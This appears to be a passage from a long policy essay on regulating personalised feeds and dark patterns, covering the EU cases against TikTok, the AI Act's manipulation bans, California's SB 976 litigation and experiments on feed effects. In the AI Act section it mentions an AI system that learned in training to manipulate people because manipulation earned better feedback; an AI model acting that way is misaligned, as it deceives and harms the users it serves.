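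Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that the point about shareholders would count against any law that costs companies money. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, he wrote, so the directors of a chemical company can't poison a river to raise the dividend. If a statute made Facebook owe loyalty to its users, obeying it would be part of the directors' job. A 2019 New York privacy bill would have explicitly put the duty to consumers before any duty to shareholders, but it didn't pass. Balkin also denied that his model would leave the companies' business unchanged, since they would have to give up whatever they earned by using data against their users. He saw the model as adding to competition law rather than replacing it.

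Balkin is right about shareholders, but the objection about the business model is harder to answer. If courts interpreted the duty of loyalty strictly, they might well decide that profiling people to sell access to them is disloyal in itself, which would lead to something like a ban on targeted advertising, one lawsuit at a time. Under a lenient interpretation, platforms would drop a few embarrassing practices, like the bedtime notification, and otherwise continue as before. Companies can't tell in advance which interpretation courts will choose, and Congress would be leaving the courts to decide whether a large industry may continue.

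A duty of loyalty to users also leaves out everyone else. Zittrain once imagined Facebook reminding people to vote only if it predicted they would support its preferred candidate. Each reminder would be true and even useful to the recipient, but the practice would harm the other candidate's supporters, some of whom may not use Facebook.

### Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers effects on the public as well as on users. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" any *systemic risks* in the EU that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

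The DSA doesn't define "systemic", but it lists the risks that platforms must consider. These include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and minors, as well as serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. A platform has to consider how severe and probable each risk is, and whether its recommender and advertising systems contribute to it. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and suggests some, such as testing and adapting its algorithms.

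In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. This was a fairly pure form of operant conditioning. The European Commission opened proceedings within weeks because TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch. It did not have to show that anyone had become addicted. TikTok suspended the rewards, and that August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

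### The February findings against TikTok

The Commission's main case against TikTok, which it opened on 19 February 2024 according to IT-Online, is much further along. The Commission published *preliminary findings* on addictive design on 6 February 2026. Such findings give its provisional view that a company has broken the law, and the company can then inspect the evidence and reply.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argues that constantly rewarding people with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. It says TikTok did not adequately assess this danger and ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

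The Commission also thinks TikTok's safeguards don't work. People can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders, and parents need time and some skill to set up the parental controls. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means.

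In July the Commission added findings on children's privacy. It objected that TikTok users aged 13 to 15 can easily make their accounts public, and that anyone on the internet can see the accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*).

### The "rabbit hole" findings

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission turned to the videos that TikTok recommends. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how *rabbit holes* can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission uses the term to mean a long run of similar videos that the system recommends because someone watched or liked a few of them.

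The Commission chose to investigate only videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules, including the trend "what I eat in a day". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) quotes an official who called these the "least harmful" category. Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials said that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken such action before against a recommendation system based on engagement.

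*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company calls rabbit holes "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even when each video is within the rules. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and excessive use. It rated the severity of the category as medium-high and harm as likely, and judged that its safeguards reduced the overall risk from medium-high to medium. Isola objects that TikTok says little about what people see after the first such video, such as how often similar ones follow or whether they become more extreme.

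She also finds that TikTok's evidence doesn't show whether its main safeguard works. This safeguard, "dispersion", is software that tries to avoid recommending several videos in a row on a theme that could become harmful through repetition. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules. For the tools that users operate themselves, TikTok reported how many people used them but not what difference they made.

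### Viewing time and stated preferences

Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that pressing the "not interested" button may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a person's choice to see less of something.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an app scores each video by the number of seconds it expects a user to watch, and takes off five points if she has marked the topic "not interested". It expects the dieting woman to watch a meal diary for 40 seconds and a clip about cordless drills for 25. The diary scores 35 and the drill clip 25, so she gets the diary. She can press the button on every diet video she sees and still get more of them, because she can't help watching. (TikTok's real system combines many more signals.)

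The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on what people explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. This would be a large change. Viewing time is useful to a platform because every user supplies it without effort, whereas many never press a button or fill in a list of interests.

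It would help the woman if she is trying to get away from diet videos, but much less if she isn't, because someone with an eating disorder may follow dieting accounts and ask for more. The Commission lists likes among the signals that lead people into rabbit holes, and a like is closer to a stated preference than viewing time is. TikTok would probably still need something like dispersion, which overrides what users appear to want. Some people find comfort in videos about sadness, so a cap on repetition would take away some of that comfort to protect others.

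TikTok denies the November findings too. It called them "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture, according to Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026). It also says it already gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission had not made a final decision on any of the three sets of findings by early December 2026. According to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), any fine is likely to come in 2027. TikTok could then appeal to the EU's courts.

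Officials told journalists that they were looking beyond TikTok, and that their investigation of the company had directly inspired a clause in the proposed KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Bot Mutiny also reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks too.

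Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International supports the case but thinks the DSA's procedure favours platforms. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026), she complains that companies write their own risk assessments without clear standards, and regulators then have to prove them inadequate. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. This would save regulators time, but it would also bring back much of the list of approved and forbidden features that a duty about effects was supposed to make unnecessary.

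### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of artificial intelligence, and two of the bans concern influence on behaviour. They have applied to companies of any size since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but calls enforcement "highly fragmented and decentralized".

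A system falls under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets every part of the definition. First, it must use a technique that is *subliminal* or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique is one that people can't consciously perceive, such as an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a system can be manipulative even if nobody meant it to be, for instance because it learned during training that manipulating people earned it better feedback.

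Second, the technique must have the aim or effect of *materially distorting* someone's behaviour. This means it must impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and thereby change what they decide. Legislators borrowed most of this test from the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices.

Third, the distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. An AI shopping assistant that tricks someone into buying a €15 warranty has probably distorted their behaviour, but hasn't harmed them enough to break this rule.

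Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique the systems use. The ban again applies only if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The authorities don't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, which makes this ban easier to apply to a child who can't stop scrolling. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in desperate financial trouble. But the listed grounds are narrow and probably don't cover someone just for being tired, lonely or recently divorced.

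### Would the AI Act cover an ordinary recommender system?

The Act almost certainly does not stop a shop from recommending drill bits to someone who has bought a drill. In its guidelines, the Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, and counts personalised recommendations as persuasion if they are based on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. The Act's preamble also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with other laws, are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

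A feed like TikTok's is less clearly safe. If the Commission is right that the "not interested" button barely works, users don't really control the feed. As an example of what Article 5(1)(b) would ban, the guidelines also describe a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and then gives unpredictable rewards to make the child play compulsively. A personalised video feed isn't very different from that game, especially if the company knows from its own data which children open the app at two in the morning.

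Even so, an authority would have to prove every element, including significant harm, and the company would argue that its feed shows people what they like. The guidelines are also non-binding, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes, so a court could read the Act more narrowly or more broadly. The Commission can pursue TikTok more easily under the DSA, which it enforces itself and which doesn't require proof of a manipulative technique.

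### Proving that the system caused the change

A duty of loyalty, the DSA and the AI Act all require a link between the system and what happened to people. Under a duty of loyalty, the woman with the bedtime setting has to show that the notification brought her back. Because Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act includes the words "thereby causing", an authority applying it also has to decide whether the system caused the effect. The Act's preamble says that nobody should presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from outside factors beyond the company's control. Article 34 of the DSA covers only risks that stem from a service or from how people use it.

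The DSA requires the least proof, because foreseeable harm is enough and a platform can break Article 34 just by failing to investigate. But this mostly shifts the work of establishing cause and effect to the platform. To assess the risk properly, TikTok has to find out whether its feed makes people sadder or whether sad people choose sad videos. Article 35 also requires it to adopt effective measures, meaning ones that change what happens to users.

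The rabbit hole case involves two causal claims. The first is that watching a few sad videos causes the feed to show many more. Investigators can check this with test accounts, as Amnesty did when it found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. The second is that the stream damages people's mental health, which test accounts can't show. The Commission's officials have kept their testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the Commission has established either claim.

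TikTok may hold better evidence. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which Martin cites, the company had a control group of about 10 per cent of its users, from whom it withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with everyone else could show what the changes achieved, but such a test has to leave some people without the safeguard. One member of the group was a 16-year-old American who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, and in August US senators demanded an explanation from TikTok.

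Even good evidence about a group may not help one person win a case. Suppose that 20 per cent of people with a bedtime setting open the app after 11.30 without a notification, and 25 per cent do so with one. A regulator can say with confidence that the notifications bring back an extra 5 people in every 100. But if the notification puts nobody off, 20 of the 25 who return would have done so anyway, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of them is 5 in 25, or 20 per cent. An ordinary civil court would need that chance to be above 50 per cent, so on these figures alone the woman would lose her case.

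## The view that new limits would do more harm than good

Opponents of new limits object to legislators restricting a feed for everyone based on evidence about averages, which may not be enough to win an individual lawsuit. These opponents include the platforms and their trade groups, as well as free speech lawyers and some civil liberties organisations that criticise the same platforms over privacy. They make four arguments, though few of them hold all four with equal conviction. They argue that personalised feeds are protected speech, that persuasion is an ordinary part of commerce, that protecting children requires checking everyone's age, and that the largest firms can most easily afford to comply.

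The speech argument is strongest in the United States, where courts can strike down a law that violates the First Amendment. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression but allows limits that are necessary and proportionate.

### How American courts test a law about feeds

An American court first asks whether a law restricts expression. If it doesn't, the state needs little more than a rational reason for it. If the law restricts expression because of its content, the court applies *strict scrutiny*, which few laws survive. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. If the law restricts expression for reasons unrelated to content, as a limit on concert noise does, the court applies *intermediate scrutiny*, and the law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

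In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court came close to deciding how this applies to feeds. Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited large platforms' ability to remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, wrote that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they use their own standards to decide which posts their main feeds show and in what order. She relied on a 1974 case in which the Court held that Florida couldn't make a newspaper print a politician's reply to its criticism.

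In a footnote, Kagan added that the Court was not dealing with "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same doubt in a separate opinion. Moody therefore supports First Amendment protection for an app that demotes racist posts because its owners object to racism, but leaves open whether that protection covers an app that ranks videos only by how long each user will probably watch.

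### California's SB 976

California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) in 2024. Suppose a 15-year-old watches three skateboarding videos. Without a parent's verifiable consent, the app may not use that history to choose a fourth for her. It may still show her skateboarding videos if she searches for them, posts from accounts she has asked to see, and videos it ranks by overall popularity. The law also requires tools for parents, including a daily limit on personalised feeds, set to one hour by default.

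The trade association NetChoice challenged the law first, with mixed results. In September 2025 a Ninth Circuit panel refused to block the feed rules (Nelson, 2025, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). The judges thought that companies' feeds might differ in how much they express the platform's own message or reflect users' preferences, so each company had to bring its own evidence. They upheld a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default, which passed intermediate scrutiny, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*. But they blocked a rule letting parents hide "like" counts. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* explains that the judges considered this rule content-based and applied strict scrutiny.

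Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately. In its complaint, Meta (2025) argued that it makes "expressive choices" when it decides which posts to show in its feeds and in what order.

On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, of the federal district court in San Jose, refused to block the feed rules while the cases continue. Each company had said that its feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these videos interesting. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Davila answered that the companies leave it to software to work out what is interesting. Meta's system, for example, estimates the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or watch it to the end, and combines such estimates into a single score. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

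Davila reasoned that a platform shows someone cat videos because that person tends to watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. He contrasted this with removing hate speech, which people at the company have judged to be bad. He held that the companies could separate the two processes. They first check posts against their rules, a step SB 976 does not affect, and then use personal data to rank the posts that remain.

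Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects this distinction in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026). He argues that programmers seem to make an editorial choice when they decide to show people what they will probably enjoy. He asks why judging a post to be bad should count as expression if judging that it will interest someone doesn't. He also points out that real feeds combine both kinds of judgment, so they don't respond "solely" to users' behaviour.

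Calvert is right that moral judgment is a poor test of what the First Amendment protects. An editor who fills a gossip magazine with whatever sells may have no moral view of it, and the magazine is still protected. The judge's comparison of feeds to a mirror also fits poorly with the reason for the law, which is that feeds are addictive, a concern nobody has about mirrors. But something can change behaviour without expressing a message, as a slot machine does, so California can consistently argue that feeds are both powerful and unexpressive.

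### What teenagers have a right to see

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that even if a platform isn't speaking when it ranks videos, the people who made the videos are, and that teenagers have their own right to receive speech. It makes this argument in a brief filed in Meta v. Bonta with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, writes that SB 976 "frustrates young people's ability to use the internet to its full potential". Chamber of Progress (2026), a technology industry group, argues that algorithms help young people find a community amid a "deluge of online content".

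Davila had already rejected a version of this argument, because SB 976 removes nothing from the platforms and minors can still search. That is a good answer for the girl who likes skateboarding, but less so for a gay teenager in a small town who doesn't yet know what to search for and may be unable to ask her parents for permission. She could still find a video through a friend or a list of popular posts, and then follow the person who made it. How much she would lose depends on how well those routes work without personalisation.

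EFF opposes state restrictions on how teenagers find posts. Since 2022 it has also called for a ban on behavioural advertising, which would cut back the trade in predictions about users.

The companies have appealed. Later in August Davila refused to suspend the rules during the appeal, because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California filed its brief in early October, calling personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children, as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

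### Regulating content and regulating the use of data

The best reply to the speech argument is that a state can limit the data a platform uses without telling it what to publish. For example, one law might forbid an app to recommend diet videos to minors, while another might forbid it to use minors' viewing history to rank anything. The first law restricts speech because of its subject. Under the second, the app could still put a diet video at the top of every teenager's feed, but it couldn't pick out the teenagers who had lingered on such videos and show them more.

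EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026) sets out this reasoning in support of California. Zuboff, Pasquale, Hartzog and Richards signed it. They argue that ranking software of this kind evaluates users, not messages, and is therefore "blind to the meaning of the media selected". As evidence, they point out that the software often amplifies posts the companies say they don't want to publish.

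This seems a better test than Davila's moral one, though it may not keep working. Software can increasingly analyse what people say and do in a video, and a platform could rank the video on that basis. EPIC would presumably answer that the software still does this to predict a reaction, and that no one at the company has a view about the video.

Restrictions on data can still violate the First Amendment. Vermont required a doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell the doctor's prescribing records for marketing, or drug companies could use them to market to the doctor. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it singled out marketing and the companies that did it, while others could use the same records for research. Davila argued that the case was different because a sales pitch is clearly speech, whereas he doubted that a personalised feed conveys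 any message.

His distinction helps California, but it would not help Congress defend a ban on targeted advertising. An advertisement is also clearly speech, and the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act would restrict the use of data for advertising but not for other purposes. Its supporters could reply that the bill treats all products alike and protects the privacy of people who never agreed to the targeting. But under current American law, a ban on using profiles to choose ads may be harder to defend than a ban on using them to rank children's videos.

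### Ohio, Florida and the cases to come

Other states have restricted accounts instead of ranking, and account restrictions affect far more speech. Ohio's 2023 law requires many websites to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 can open an account. In February 2024 a federal district judge called this a "breathtakingly blunt instrument" for reducing harm to children, and in April 2025 he blocked the law permanently. He also objected that it treated websites differently based on their content, for example by exempting established news outlets. The Sixth Circuit ruled on Ohio's appeal in June 2026, and its decision now determines whether Ohio can enforce the law.

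Florida bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. The law covers platforms based partly on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and on how long children spend on them. In November 2025, a divided Eleventh Circuit panel let Florida enforce the law while the case continued. The majority thought the law probably restricted platforms for their design rather than their content, and would therefore pass intermediate scrutiny.

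California's SB 976 restricts less than either law, because a teenager whose parents refuse consent still has an account and can read whatever she finds. Someone who agrees with the Ohio judge could therefore accept it. The Ninth Circuit could also decide that feeds are expressive and still uphold SB 976, if it followed the Florida majority's approach. The outcome also matters to New York, which passed a similar law on feeds in 2024.

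### Section 230 and the 2,400 lawsuits

Platforms have a separate defence against lawsuits under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a customer writes on Facebook that a drill shop's owner is a thief, the owner can sue the customer, but not Facebook, for libel. Supporters of Section 230 argue that without it, platforms would delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit, including true complaints.

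It is unclear how far this covers design. People suing over addictive features, like K.G.M. in Los Angeles, blame the design and not any particular post. The companies reply that nobody would scroll through an endless feed of blank screens, so any harm must come from the videos. Both arguments are plausible, and the answer may depend on the feature. A lawsuit over recommended videos depends much more on what other people posted than one over a badly designed parental control does.

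The companies wanted the Ninth Circuit to decide before trial whether Section 230 also covers claims that they failed to warn users about addictive design. On 10 August 2026 the court declined because it considered the appeal premature, which let some 2,400 federal lawsuits proceed (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*). In American federal courts, a party usually cannot appeal until the case ends. Some immunities from being sued are an exception, because a trial would destroy the protection they give. But the judges held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). The companies can raise the defence again after judgment.

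Platforms that win the First Amendment argument could weaken their defence under Section 230. Anderson v. TikTok (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a choking challenge when TikTok had recommended videos of it. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a platform expresses itself through its recommendations, as Moody suggests, those recommendations are its own speech and Section 230 doesn't protect them. Platforms answer that publishers have always chosen among other people's writing, and that Congress meant to protect that choice. This answer is consistent, but it would leave nobody liable for the choice of videos, and a legislator could reasonably decide that this is too much protection.

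### Persuasion as ordinary commerce

The economist Friedrich Hayek defended commercial persuasion in a 1961 reply to John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy. Hayek wrote that people learn almost all their wants from others, including their taste for music and literature, and that this doesn't make the wants worthless. He added that a producer is only one influence among many and can't determine what any particular person wants. On this view, the drill shop's "last nudge" is the kind of persuasion shop assistants have always used, and better prediction mainly means that people unlikely to buy a drill see fewer ads for one.

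American courts have given this view some legal force. In Sorrell, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a state that "finds expression too persuasive" may not silence it for that reason. Advertising also informs people. A maker of chisels for left-handed carpenters may find customers only because a platform can predict who they are. A ban on profiling could hurt her more than it would hurt a national chain that can advertise to everyone.

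However, the law already restricts some methods of persuasion in commerce. The US Supreme Court doesn't extend free-speech protection to misleading advertisements, and many countries give people time to cancel purchases from door-to-door salesmen. Critics of platforms can also use Hayek's argument against them. A drill manufacturer is one influence among many, but a platform selects a large share of what someone sees in an evening, measures her reaction and adjusts the next item. Whether that is more than ordinary salesmanship depends on how much platforms change people's behaviour. Even if the effect is large, someone who thinks adults should be free to give in to a good sales pitch may not object.

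### Age checks

For now, SB 976's ban applies only to users a company actually knows are minors. From January 2027, companies must follow the state attorney general's rules for assessing age. Opponents point out that a law meant to limit data collection may increase it. Adults would lose some anonymity, and hackers could steal their documents from anyone who stored them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Biometric Update's *Opposition to California age verification law makes allies of Big Tech, non-profits* reports that EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology raised similar objections to a separate California law on children's privacy.

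Platforms can estimate age from behaviour instead of asking for documents, but some estimates will be wrong. Suppose a platform has a million users in California, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its software classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It identifies 95,000 minors but mistakes 45,000 adults for minors. Almost a third of the people it restricts are adults, who may have to send a document to get their feed back.

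EPIC (2024) replied that SB 976, unlike laws that courts have blocked elsewhere, doesn't make an age check a condition of using a platform. An adult who refuses the check could still read and post, but might have to do without a personalised feed. Under another California law, which takes effect in January 2027, anyone setting up an account on a phone or computer will be asked for the user's age or birth date, and apps will receive only an age bracket. This avoids the need for identity documents, but relies on people telling the truth.

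Rules that cover everyone, which EDRi prefers, avoid the problem entirely. The objection is therefore not a reason to oppose a ban on profiling people of any age or an off switch for all users, though many opponents of limits would dislike those measures even more.

### Compliance costs

Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that a company with Facebook's resources can easily comply with regulation that a start-up would struggle with. If age checks, lawyers and record-keeping cost any platform $2 million a year, that would be a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million, but about a thousandth of 1 per cent of Meta's. If the start-up closed as a result, the rules would leave users who dislike Instagram with one fewer alternative and strengthen Meta, the company legislators were worried about.

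Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small firms, as the DSA does for many of its duties. SB 976's definition of a covered service does not mention size. The cost also depends on the kind of rule. An annual risk assessment requires staff, but a start-up that never builds profiles can easily comply with a ban on using them. Such a ban might even help the start-up compete, because it lacks the years of behavioural data that make a large platform's predictions better. But a rule like Maryland's opt-out, which does not cover data from a platform's own service, would favour the largest platforms.

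Meta says California's restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" to minors, according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). If so, the law would burden the largest platforms with much more than paperwork. Researchers have measured how the GDPR and Apple's privacy rules affected large and small firms, and their findings are better evidence than either side's predictions.

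### What evidence could settle

The cost argument depends almost entirely on facts. Its supporters would have little reason to keep making it if small firms turned out to gain from limits on profiling. The age argument is partly factual, since better technology could make age checks more accurate and less reliant on documents. But people would still disagree about how many adults a state may inconvenience to protect one child.

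Whether a feed is speech depends partly on how the software works, but no experiment can show whether choosing posts by predicted viewing time deserves the same protection as a newspaper editor's choices. Whether a feed is speech also determines how much evidence a state needs to justify restricting it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation between playing the games and aggression. If the Ninth Circuit holds that feeds are expressive and applies strict scrutiny, California may have to prove that personalised feeds harm children, whereas under Davila's reasoning it needs only a rational basis for thinking that they do.

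Evidence about sleep might not settle the disagreement over personalised feeds. Even if researchers proved that the feeds reduce the average teenager's sleep by twenty minutes a night, a free speech lawyer could still think that a 16-year-old shouldn't need her mother's permission to see recommended videos. Her mother might object to a company studying what keeps her daughter watching, even with proof that the feeds don't reduce sleep at all.

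## How much platforms change what people do

Zuboff thinks platforms can reliably shape what people do, while Hayek thought any one seller was a minor influence on a customer's wants. Much of the disagreement about new limits depends on whose view better describes today's feeds and chatbots. An off switch is probably enough if a personalised feed adds a minute to the time someone spends on it each evening, but a switch that few people find looks inadequate if the feed adds an hour.

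The best way to measure how much a platform changes what people do is to divide people at random into two groups, change something for one group, and compare what they do afterwards. Because the groups are random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change. Some researchers give their results in percentage points and others in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone in the middle who moves up by 0.36 standard deviations overtakes about 14 in every 100 people, while someone who moves up by 0.034 overtakes about one.

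### Screens that ask for a decision

Some of the largest effects come from changing the screen on which people accept or refuse an offer. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults about privacy. They then told participants that they had been signed up for an identity theft protection plan, free at first but with a monthly fee later.

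One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The accept option said "recommended", the only alternative was "other options", and anyone who chose that had to state that she did not wish to protect her data. The third group also faced up to three more screens with ten-second countdowns, and then a confusing request to confirm. Strahilevitz (2022) gave the results in a presentation to California's privacy agency, also called *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. The plan's acceptance rate was 11 per cent with the plain screen, 26 per cent with the mild patterns and 42 per cent with the aggressive ones. (The last figure falls to 37 per cent if people who abandoned the survey count as refusing.)

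The aggressive version made people angry but the mild one didn't, so a company that uses mild tricks may never hear a complaint. In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, the researchers also varied the price. At $8.99 a month, 19.8 per cent accepted the plan, and at $38.99, 17.3 per cent did, a difference chance could explain. They then asked some people whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third said yes, which counted as accepting, but only half of those people knew they had accepted.

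Nobody paid anything in these experiments, and most people in the second one expected to cancel after the free month, so the rates for a real subscription could be quite different. But interface tricks also work outside surveys. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie banners they saw on ordinary websites. Hiding options behind an extra click changed their choices most, while purely visual tricks had smaller effects.

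The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an experiment in which Strahilevitz and three colleagues tested sceptics' claim that people who care about their privacy will look after themselves. They built a convincing imitation of a video streaming site and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up, which involved making six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time, but several dark patterns still led many of these people to give up data. Less educated people had been more susceptible to mild dark patterns in the earlier experiments, but this time the tricks worked across all levels of education.

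However, a design can change people's choices without harming them. Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, in *The transaction test* (2026), tried to distinguish harm from a mere change in choice with 7,430 people in six EU countries. They first asked what each person would pay to keep her data private. Then they offered her two entertainment packages, one of which was cheaper but involved selling her data, and set the discount €2.50 below the value she had given. Someone who valued her privacy at €4 would save only €1.50 by giving it up, so choosing the cheaper package went against her stated preference. On a plain page, 38 per cent of people chose it anyway. With dark patterns, 47 per cent did, and asking them to confirm their choice made no difference.

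In a second experiment, the researchers assigned the values and used the same emotional wording and coloured button to promote either package. Promoting the cheaper one raised the share of mistaken choices by 18 percentage points, and promoting the private one lowered it by 15. A regulator who tested only whether a design changes behaviour would object to both versions. The high rate of mistakes on the plain page also suggests that many people would still choose badly if every trick were removed.

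### Facebook's feed experiments

Researchers have usually found smaller effects from changing what people see than from changing how they choose. In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts from friends and others fewer negative ones. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less positively themselves, a difference of about one word in a thousand. Many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them, which is a good objection however small the effect was. The result is weak evidence about moods, because people may copy their friends' tone without feeling any different.

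Around the 2020 American election, academics and Meta ran much longer experiments on people who had agreed to take part. In one, Guess and colleagues gave about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers detected no change in how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics. In another, Nyhan and colleagues showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude.

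Opponents of limits can fairly cite these results against the claim that feeds are driving Americans apart. But in 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta's emergency measures around the election had reduced untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed. The original researchers had therefore compared the chronological feed partly with a milder algorithm than Facebook's usual one.

### Two experiments on X

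A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways, and some of the effects could cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and their study appeared in *Science* in 2025. They asked 1,256 American users of X to install a browser extension, and used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added a few to other people's.

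Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American society, which makes two degrees sound like a lot. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. But the intervention was also small. It lasted only a week, the extension added only about 11 posts a day, and three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

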